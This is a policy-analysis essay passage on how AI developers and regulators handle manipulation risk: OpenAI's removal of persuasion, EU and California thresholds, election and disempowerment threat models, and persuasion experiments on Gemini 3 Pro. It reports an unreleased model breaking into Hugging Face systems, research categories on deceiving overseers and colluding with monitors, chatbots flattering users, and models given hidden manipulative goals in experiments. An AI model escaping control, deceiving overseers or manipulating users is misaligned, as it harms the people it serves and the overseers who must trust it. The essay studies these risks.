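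*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, reports reactions to the downgrade. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral. He suggested that OpenAI might now leave persuasion to society and regulators or to its own usage rules, and noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested.

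Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other policy organizations, said OpenAI was ignoring context. She argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. OpenAI could treat harm to an individual child as serious, and address it through child-safety rules, without changing a list reserved for mass casualties and enormous losses. The case of authoritarian states is harder to dismiss, since manipulation there could affect a whole population that has few other sources of information.

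Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected to the timing, saying it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Her worry has some basis, because OpenAI's earlier rules barred it from releasing a model whose risk remained above medium. Recent models were already at medium for persuasion, so a rise of one level could have blocked a release. But in the same revision OpenAI abolished the low and medium levels for every category, saying they had played no part in its operational work. Mowshowitz regretted that change too, because the lower levels had helped outsiders see how dangerous each model was becoming. Nothing OpenAI has published establishes whether it was avoiding an inconvenient limit or discarding a category that had never fitted.

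The best defense of the removal came from a safety researcher outside OpenAI whom *Fortune* did not name. He thought it reasonable to handle disinformation and other malicious persuasion through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, is less clearly defined than a weapons or cyber risk, and can do good as well as harm. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A safeguard that made a model less persuasive might have made those conversations less effective. A company with a test it doesn't trust and a threshold it can't connect to harm will either ignore the results or hold back useful models on poor evidence.

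This is a good reason not to let a persuasion score decide whether a model is released, but a much weaker reason to stop developing the tests, especially since OpenAI had just created a second list for risks it did not yet know how to measure.

### Why nuclear risk kept a place and persuasion did not

OpenAI's second list, Research Categories, covers capabilities that don't meet the entry criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. For each one, the company promises to develop the threat model, improve the science of measurement and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, receives the results of periodic reviews and can recommend changes.

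The revision that removed persuasion also moved nuclear and radiological risk to this list. Because of the secrecy and physical barriers around nuclear weapons, it is unclear how well the risk can be measured and how much a model could add to it. Persuasion raises similar doubts, but OpenAI kept nuclear risk under review and placed persuasion on neither list.

One difference could justify making nuclear risk a Research Category but not persuasion. A nuclear explosion could undoubtedly exceed the severity floor, and government specialists whom OpenAI can consult have the knowledge it lacks. If OpenAI believes that persuasion could not cause severe harm, then persuasion doesn't qualify even as a Research Category, but the company has not made that case. It has said that persuasion needs solutions from society, which addresses who should act but not how severe the harm could be.

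A year later, OpenAI's legal framework listed harmful manipulation among its systemic risks, which OpenAI defines as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". The EU code required the company to cover manipulation, and the legal framework uses a lower severity threshold, so the listing is not an admission that the 2025 decision was wrong. But it does make it harder to explain why the company's own framework doesn't include manipulation even as a research entry.

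The rest of the list makes the omission look odder. One Research Category, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI's definition includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which means tricking people into giving access or information. Another category, undermining safeguards, includes deception and collusion with the models that oversee a system. OpenAI therefore studies whether a model could fool an employee during a cyberattack or deceive its overseers, but has no category for manipulation of the public. In the cases it kept, deception is a step toward a harm that the framework already covers.

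Mowshowitz objects more broadly to the framework's reliance on named threats, arguing that a developer will fail if it defends only against moves it can describe in detail. OpenAI's first version of the framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had yet identified, but the 2025 version dropped it. However, a category without a threat model gives testers nothing specific to test and no result that would stop a release.

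An incident in 2026 partly supports him. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. But OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity, with a detailed threat model and two thresholds, so listing a risk did not ensure that the company would anticipate it.

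### How the words "single incident" exclude diffuse harm

A severity floor keeps ordinary risks out of a framework. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets a much lower one: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than OpenAI's. But the law also requires the harm to arise from a single incident, and for manipulation that requirement matters more than the lower thresholds, which might otherwise admit more kinds of harm.

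The California test compares the damage from each incident with the floor, whereas a limit on total harm would compare the sum across all incidents. Suppose a chatbot cheats people out of $500 each in separate conversations, and each conversation counts as its own incident. The total reaches the $1 billion floor at two million victims, but the largest single incident remains at $500 however many victims there are.

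In this sense, the way the law is written excludes diffuse harm. Evidence that manipulation does enormous damage in total would not change the result, because the test doesn't involve adding up separate harms. Deaths scattered across many homes are excluded for the same reason.

A lawyer could argue that a coordinated influence campaign is a single incident because it has one organizer and one plan. A lawyer could say the same of a faulty update that made a chatbot manipulative, since it could reach all the chatbot's users on the same day. Either argument might succeed. Investigators would then have to trace more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in losses, to that campaign or update, and manipulation rarely leaves enough evidence to do that.

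California also counts an incident only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. Theft includes theft by false pretenses, so an incident in which an autonomous system defrauded someone of more than a billion dollars could qualify. Harm from persuasive messages that a propagandist used a model to write would not qualify, however severe it was.

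Lawmakers have a practical reason to write rules this way. Of 100 million adults who use a chatbot, several hundred thousand will die in an ordinary year whatever it tells them, and some will have discussed their illness or despair with it. Under a law that added up scattered deaths, someone would have to decide whether the model had contributed to each one. An incident gives a regulator a date and a chain of events to investigate. But whether the rule applies then depends on how visible a harm is as well as how large.

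Five thousand deaths spread over five years and forty countries would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. But the framework also requires the harm to be immediately felt or beyond remedy, and the wording is ambiguous about what counts as a remedy. Each death is irreversible, yet the company could prevent further ones by changing or withdrawing the model. If being able to stop the harm counts as a remedy, the framework excludes most diffuse harms, though not explicitly.

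### Europe's fixed list and the other developers

The EU code of practice includes manipulation without an entry test. Developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. In April 2025, according to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament objected that the latest draft had made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The final code, published that July, made assessing harmful manipulation mandatory.

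A fixed list of risks prevents a developer from defining manipulation as out of scope, but it can't supply a method for addressing it. OpenAI's legal framework names manipulation, as the code requires, but sets no risk tiers for it. When OpenAI published that document in May 2026, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach and the new document as an application of "relevant parts" of that framework to particular legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). The *Preparedness Framework* had no part on manipulation to apply, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from it a year earlier.

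Google added its manipulation threshold two months after the final EU code. Like OpenAI, it reserves its framework for severe harm, but it reached the opposite conclusion about manipulation. Much of the disagreement comes from how each company treats slow harm. OpenAI's criteria can exclude a risk because its harm develops slowly, while Google considers slowness only when deciding how tightly to guard the model. Google's approach suits a harm whose eventual size is unknown, since the company has to keep testing for it, but its threshold is difficult to apply.

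OpenAI's 2025 decision brought it closer to the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz had praised the first *Preparedness Framework* for including persuasion because other companies' frameworks did not. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models but judged the capability not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Unlike OpenAI's reason, this one depends on the state of knowledge, so better research could overturn it without any change to the severity floor. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) have no category for manipulation.

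| Document | Covers manipulation? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, December 2023 | Yes | Persuasion rated from low to critical |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, October 2024 | No | Acknowledged as a potential risk, without commitments |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | Only in part | Covers cyber, chemical and biological risks; large-scale scams come under cyber |
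| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2025 | No | Covers weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | No | Usage rules, the Model Spec and misuse investigations instead |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Yes | One of four risks that developers must always assess |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework*, August 2025 | No separate category | Covers malicious use and loss of control |
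| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025 | Yes | Exploratory capability threshold |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, 2025 | Hardly ever | Damage must come from a single incident of a listed kind |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Yes | Named as a systemic risk, with no estimate of severity or probability |

A company's own framework no longer sets all of its obligations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU code in 2025, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter, which contains the duty to assess manipulation. Meta declined to sign, but the AI Act still applies to the models it offers in Europe. How thorough a signatory's assessment must be remains unsettled when the developer is also allowed to write the standard for judging it.

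### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI has an opportunity to reconsider. On August 18, 2026, it announced changes to its safety practices after the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its model Astra might reach the critical cyber threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that were once hypothetical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the aim as combining monitoring, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and security across training and deployment. OpenAI gave no date for the new version and did not mention persuasion.

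The new framework was not among the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9. On November 17, OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two new models, Astra and Sol. The report still uses the three Tracked Categories of April 2025. OpenAI rated both models critical for cybersecurity and high for biological and chemical capabilities, and rated Astra high for self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). It gave neither model a rating for persuasion.

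The changes OpenAI has described so far respond to models that attack computer systems or escape control. Its expanded monitoring looks for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model could manipulate a user without doing any of these things.

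## Tracing the path from a model to the harm

A developer that includes manipulation in its framework has to work out how a model's words could lead to severe damage. Voter manipulation is the natural case for trying the step-by-step method used for weapons, because it has an actor, a goal and a date.

### Six steps to a changed election

Suppose a small group with a capable model and no political party behind it wants to change who wins a national election. The group has to write messages, get them to voters, hold their attention, change what they believe and change how they vote. It has to do this to enough people, in the right places, to change the result.

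AI helps most with the writing. A model can produce thousands of versions of a message in any major language, each adapted to its reader, at almost no cost. But writing was rarely the obstacle, since most literate adults can write a political message and a group that wanted better ones could always hire a copywriter. Automating this step therefore does little for the group's overall chances of success.

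Reaching people is harder. New accounts have no followers, platforms remove fake networks, and advertising costs money. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert influence operations that had used its models, and reported that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. Models have improved greatly since then, and AI agents could now run many accounts that behave like ordinary people. Distribution is the nearest thing to a bottleneck in this scenario, but it differs from a missing laboratory skill because parties, broadcasters and influencers already have audiences, and other groups can buy one. A company with a popular chatbot can already reach millions of users.

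The audience also has to pay attention. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter users' exposure to Russian influence accounts during the 2016 US election campaign. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and exposure was concentrated among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. A chatbot could hold attention better, because people can scroll past a post, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate has chosen to listen and may stay for many turns.

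Experiments show that such conversations can change opinions, but there is no level of skill below which persuasion always fails. Even a clumsy canvasser persuades a few people, and a better model persuades somewhat more people and shifts their opinions somewhat further.

Someone whose opinion changes may still vote the same way. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Those campaigns used tools such as mail, phone calls and canvassers, so chatbots could still have a larger effect. AI's added effect on votes is hard to measure because ballots are secret and researchers mostly have to rely on what people say they did. A campaign can also reduce its opponents' votes without changing anyone's political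 beliefs, by giving their supporters the wrong polling date.

Whether the shifted votes change the result depends more on how close the election is than on the model, so the same model could decide an election in one country but not in another. A margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidency in 2000, while in a landslide a campaign could sway a hundred thousand people without changing the result.

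In a weapons model, an actor who cannot pass the hardest step fails, however well the other steps go. In the election scenario, strength at one step can make up for weakness at another. A message that is half as persuasive can sway just as many voters if it reaches twice as many. Evaluators therefore cannot conclude that the campaign would fail just because one ability is missing.

### What breaks the chain

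The list of steps also leaves out how voters, opponents and the media respond. Voters who notice that someone is trying to influence them can become harder to influence. Jedlička's critique of AI risk scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites research on reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels pushed. But a person who has accepted one false story from a source may accept the next more readily. In both cases, the chance of success at one step depends on what happened earlier, so an analyst can't multiply the chances as if the steps were independent.

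Opponents can use the same models. If AI makes each side's campaign more persuasive by the same amount, the result may not change, even though testing either campaign alone would show a large effect. An analyst therefore can't infer much about the outcome from one actor's uplift without also knowing what the others will do.

Later steps on the list also affect earlier ones. Recommendation systems promote whatever people react to, which affects what people see and react to next. Journalists who expose a campaign also spread its message. The campaign revises its messages based on the responses, so "produce messages" comes both before and after "change beliefs".

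Some damage does not depend on the later steps. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's account of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, if enough voters believe that AI stole an election, they may refuse to accept the result, even if the campaign never changed a vote.

Finally, too many other causes act at the same time to isolate the effect of manipulation. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign that had promoted the winner. The court did not establish how many votes the campaign had changed. Doing so would require separating its effect from those of the economy, the other candidates and everything else voters had seen, and nobody can rerun the election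 without the campaign. Analysts therefore have little past experience with which to correct a model of the next campaign.

### Structural risk

An election campaign has someone behind it, but some explanations of harm involve no attacker. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that people who sort AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm, either a person misusing a system or a system malfunctioning. They proposed a structural perspective, which means looking at how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology.

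If the harm would have been much less likely had one person been more careful, it makes sense to concentrate on that person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations one person's caution would leave the risk about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables pushed states to mobilize either quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped start the war and widen it. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. They acknowledge that scholars still dispute how much the railways mattered.

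Competition between chatbot companies could have a similar effect. If users prefer a chatbot that flatters them, a company that makes its product more candid may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to keep the flattery even if all of them dislike it. Testing a model would reveal the flattery but not the competitive pressure behind it. A rule that applied to every company would do more than one company's restraint, which might only move users elsewhere.

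Nearly every harm has structural causes, so the label "structural" may distinguish very little. It can also obscure who is to blame. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project. The engineers were under pressure, but a different decision by a few identifiable people would probably have saved the victim's life.

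In the discussion of the essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the word "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organization was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. That makes structural risk less useful as a category, but investigators can still use the idea to look for causes. For example, they can hold Uber's engineers responsible and still ask why the engineers thought switching off the brake was worth the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does treat systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, as a separate category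 from misuse and malfunctions.

The structural perspective leads a developer to consider a wider range of causes and remedies. It does not produce a probability of harm, and because the danger lies in competition between companies, it gives little reason to set a capability threshold for any one model.

### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how moderate harms might add up to a catastrophe. It contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a very advanced AI system causes an abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

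The argument uses four stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance begins, spreads through the connections, and grows as failures overload other parts or feed back on themselves. Beyond a critical threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

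Her illustration, set in 2040, is a "perfect storm" of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilization, and violations of rights. AI assistants adapt their influence to each person, and each success makes people easier to influence again. False content makes reasoned public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A shock that a healthier society would have survived could then cause a collapse.

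If Kasirzadeh is right, a developer who builds a threat model by working backward from the catastrophe will tend to find the trigger and miss the reasons it was so destructive. The developer could also correctly judge each of the harms too small to meet its severity floor.

Jedlička's main criticism is that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. He expects AI to provoke organized resistance, as earlier technologies did. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Societies could also follow different paths because their institutions differ. The European Union's stronger social protections, for example, might absorb job losses that would cause more conflict in the United States.

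This is a serious gap, but resistance does not always slow a harm. Jedlička admits that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it, so resistance becomes part of the spiral. Her account of accumulating risk also allows for temporary recoveries within a worsening trend. The two mainly disagree about whether societies repair damage faster than it builds up, and neither measures that.

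Kasirzadeh also doesn't specify where the critical threshold lies. She suggests that setting it would require risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and continual monitoring. Until someone sets it, an observer can't easily tell a society close to collapse from one with several serious but ordinary problems.

### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, a path to catastrophe that needs neither an attacker nor a collapse. Kulveit summarizes the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. Economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because people are extremely useful to them. When human thinking stops being useful, we should expect these systems to serve people less well.

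In the economy, firms replace workers with AI, and people lose their wages and their influence over business decisions. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labor has less reason to look after them. In culture, AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit people's psychological weaknesses. The losses reinforce one another, since people with less economic power find it harder to defend their political rights, and a less responsive state does less to protect their income. Manipulation can speed this up, but the argument would still hold if every AI system were honest.

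A smaller version of the process could begin at work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, considers teams of people and AI whose output reflects different values from the work people do alone. If such teams outcompete people working alone because they are faster or more capable, a growing share of important work could move away from human values without anyone deciding that it should.

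Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that this is a separate danger. The versions he finds convincing involve either misaligned AI or a small human elite gaining power over everyone else. He argues that people would still own capital after losing their wages, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. A few dozen leaders of states and AI companies, advised by truthful AI, would foresee their own loss of power and have strong reason to prevent it. Davidson guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, so much of the work on it can wait.

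Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. Similarly, an AI system that serves a government department may serve the institution rather than the minister nominally in charge. Kulveit also objected that consumers' tastes can't keep culture in check if AI-made culture forms those tastes. Another participant thought the royal example supported the opposite conclusion, because kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew about those executions.

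The main question is whether institutions serve people because they need people or because people own and formally control them. If ownership and votes are enough, people could survive losing their economic usefulness. Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that everyone will lose power, but much weaker against the claim that most people will, which he accepts as a risk. Most people might experience little difference between these two outcomes.

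His advice to wait depends on people still being able to act later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent loss of any realistic way to restore it. An analyst would need to detect the decline while influence could still be restored, and would first have to decide which forms of influence matter, which is partly a moral judgment. The paper scores human agency from 0 to 1 but does not specify how it is shared among people.

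*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a version of the scenario into a flowchart. In the flowchart, more capable AI leads to widespread use, which displaces workers, who can no longer afford basic necessities. The accompanying analysis describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents and no single defining event. The flowchart helps show where a government might intervene, for example by protecting incomes, but it omits most of the feedback that makes the process non-linear. Most of its points of intervention are also outside an AI developer's control.

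### How developers and regulators cope

Developers have to assess manipulation before these debates are settled. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google focused on high-risk domains that its own experts judged "least remote". In effect, it asked which subjects make disaster easiest to imagine instead of how manipulation would lead to disaster. This gives evaluators topics to test, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on a few people's judgment. It could also miss a harm that builds up through millions of ordinary conversations outside those domains.

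The European Commission's code of practice requires more. For each risk a developer identifies, it requires scenarios, a risk model built with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, and an estimate of probability and severity, which can be as coarse as "moderate". For manipulation, "state-of-the-art" is a low standard because the field has so few established methods.

In March 2026, the Commission and developers that had signed the code discussed how to develop realistic manipulation scenarios for chatbots, applications built by other companies and AI agents, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. The setting determines how much of the path from model to harm a developer can see. A company can examine a conversation in its own chatbot, but it may never learn what happened to a speech that a customer's application generated.

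A realistic scenario gives testers something definite to simulate, but it describes only one way harm could occur. Even a long list of scenarios can't show how likely they are or whether the one that matters is missing.

### Methods that do not need a chain

Causal loop diagrams come from system dynamics, a branch of the systems analysis that Kasirzadeh uses. The analyst writes down quantities that change and joins them with arrows, marked plus if the two quantities move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions. Suppose people rely more on chatbots for news. Newspapers earn less (minus), so they do less reporting (plus), and people then rely on chatbots even more (minus). A loop with an even number of minus signs, like this one, reinforces the original change. A loop with an odd number is balancing, meaning that it counteracts the change. For instance, heavier reliance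 on chatbots could lead to more public scandals about their errors, which would reduce trust and then reliance.

Drawing both loops answers part of Jedlička's criticism, because the diagram then includes resistance as well as escalation. But the signs do not show which loop is stronger. If each trip around a loop returns a fraction *g* of the original change, the total effect is 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) when *g* is between −1 and 1. A *g* of 0.5 doubles the original change and a *g* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, while a balancing loop with a *g* of −0.5 reduces it by a third. If *g* is 1 or more, the change grows without limit. Nobody can currently estimate *g* precisely enough for trust in the news, so the diagram is better for finding places to intervene than for predicting damage.

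Systems-theoretic process analysis, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at MIT, deals with accidents in which every part works as designed. It treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst names the losses to prevent, then diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too short or too long a time. Finally, the analyst asks why a controller might make that mistake, which is often because it has a false picture of what is happening.

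The method works well for analyzing a chatbot that makes its users dependent. The developer controls the chatbot's behavior through training and gets feedback from user ratings. If flattered users give high ratings, the developer will believe the chatbot is helping them and will train it to flatter them more. An analyst can identify this hazard without assuming an attacker, a broken component or a fixed sequence of events. The analysis also suggests collecting evidence of users' wellbeing that doesn't depend on how pleased they were with a conversation.

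Leveson's method doesn't estimate probabilities, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether a hazard exceeds a severity floor. It also requires a controller, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity as a whole has no defined center of authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop. An analyst can diagram most of the controls around a company's product and some of those around an election, because election authorities and platforms have defined powers. For gradual disempowerment, the analyst would have to leave much of the diagram blank.

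Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, offers a way to decide what kind of answer is possible before choosing a method. His 2010 *Nature* article, *Keep it complex*, separates knowledge of what could happen from knowledge of how likely it is. The combinations give four conditions, each suited to different methods.

| | Likelihoods well understood | Likelihoods poorly understood |
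|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes clear and agreed** | Risk: calculate expected harm | Uncertainty: use scenarios, ranges and tests of assumptions |
| **Outcomes unclear or disputed** | Ambiguity: compare the judgments of different groups | Ignorance: monitor, keep decisions reversible and avoid relying on one approach |

Google's cyber cost model is an attempt to treat attacks as risk in this strict sense. A biological attack is closer to uncertainty, because everyone agrees that an epidemic would be terrible but nobody knows how likely one is. An AI campaign in an election also involves ambiguity. Even a perfect count of the votes it changed would not settle whether it had manipulated those voters or honestly persuaded them, and the two sides would probably disagree. Gradual disempowerment comes closest to ignorance, since analysts cannot yet list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities.

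Stirling warns that advisers come under pressure to treat all four conditions as risk and to produce a single answer. His scheme doesn't settle which condition applies, and a company might prefer to claim ignorance of a danger it could have studied. But the scheme exposes a weakness in the estimates that the EU code allows. A developer could write "moderate" because it had calculated a moderate risk, because its experts disagreed about whether the outcome was harmful, or because it had no idea, and a regulator could not tell which from the word alone.

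## Measuring how well a model manipulates people

A developer can measure how a conversation with a model affects the person having it, which is one link in the path from the model to a harm. The developer's estimate of manipulation risk therefore doesn't have to rest on expert opinion alone.

Researchers measure efficacy, which is how often or how far a model's attempts change people's beliefs or actions, and propensity, which is how often the model attempts manipulation, whether or not it works. They can measure propensity from transcripts alone, so an automated test can cover thousands of conversations cheaply. DarkBench, one such test, checks for flattery and for tricks that keep users talking. Efficacy tests need human volunteers because researchers can't tell from a transcript whether the reader's mind changed.

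Most efficacy tests resemble drug trials. Researchers ask people for their opinion, assign them at random to talk to a model or do something else, and then ask again. Other influences, such as news and family, should affect both groups about equally, so a difference between the groups comes from the conversation or from chance. This lets researchers trace an effect to its cause for a single conversation, which nobody can do for a whole election.

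### Nine experiments on one model

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments of this kind on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. In each country, one experiment dealt with public policy, one with personal finance and one with health.

Participants first placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies they judged a proposal, such as ending federal funding for American public broadcasters or replacing Indian farm subsidies with cash. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies they chose between two invented supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some users groggy, and a slower one with few side effects.

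About a third of the participants then read flip cards that favored one side. The others chatted for at least five turns with the model, which also argued for one side. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a conversation relative to one-sided reading, not relative to no information.

The model had a hidden goal in every conversation and was instructed either to use manipulative cues ("explicit steering") or not to deceive ("non-explicit steering").

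Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change in belief. People who started out neutral or leaning the model's way counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. People who started on the opposite side counted as flipping if they crossed the midpoint.

Participants could also act. Depending on the study, they could sign a petition or donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake a $1 bonus on their investment plan, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. In the finance and health studies, they could also ask to speak to an adviser. The researchers told participants afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

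### Reading an odds ratio

The researchers report most of their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who experienced it divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means the conversation had the same effect as the cards.

The largest effect came from the finance studies. Among people who could strengthen their belief, 316 of those who talked to the explicitly steered model did so and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. Of those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio, calculated from the unrounded odds, is 4.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.65 to 6.21.

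The share of people whose belief grew stronger was 49% after a conversation and 17% after the cards, which makes it 2.9 times as large, not 4.76 times. The 4.76 is an odds ratio, and odds ratios exaggerate the difference whenever an outcome is common. Readers who mistake them for ratios of people will overestimate the model's power.

The table gives the shares for every outcome, calculated from the published counts, with the odds ratio against the cards in parentheses.

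| Outcome | Flip cards | Hidden goal only | Told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| **Finance:** belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
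| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Staked the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| **Health:** belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

### Beliefs moved more than behavior

On public policy, the model changed opinions more easily than actions. Compared with the cards, the explicitly steered model raised the share of people who flipped their opinion by about 18 percentage points and the share who signed a petition by about 7. It raised the share who donated by less than 3 points, which was not statistically significant. A threat model that treats every changed opinion as a changed action would therefore overestimate the harm.

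In the finance studies, talking to the model did make people significantly more willing to stake their bonus. But they staked it on whatever plan they had settled on, including a cautious one. This suggests the conversation made people more confident in their plan, which isn't quite the same as getting them to do what the model was promoting.

In health, the model with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, and neither version had a significant effect on behavior. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics may have made its conversation dull. Participants who talked to the model with only a hidden goal found it more repetitive in health and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy.

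The health cards were also unusually persuasive. The researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards resembled analysts' opinions. Finance has the highest odds ratios partly because its cards had so little effect. Among people who talked to the explicitly steered model, beliefs grew stronger least often in finance (49%) and most often in health (59%). The ranking of the three subjects therefore depends on what the researchers compared the model with.

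The differences between countries were large. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in fewer than half. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to act but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. A developer that tested only in Britain would have missed these differences.

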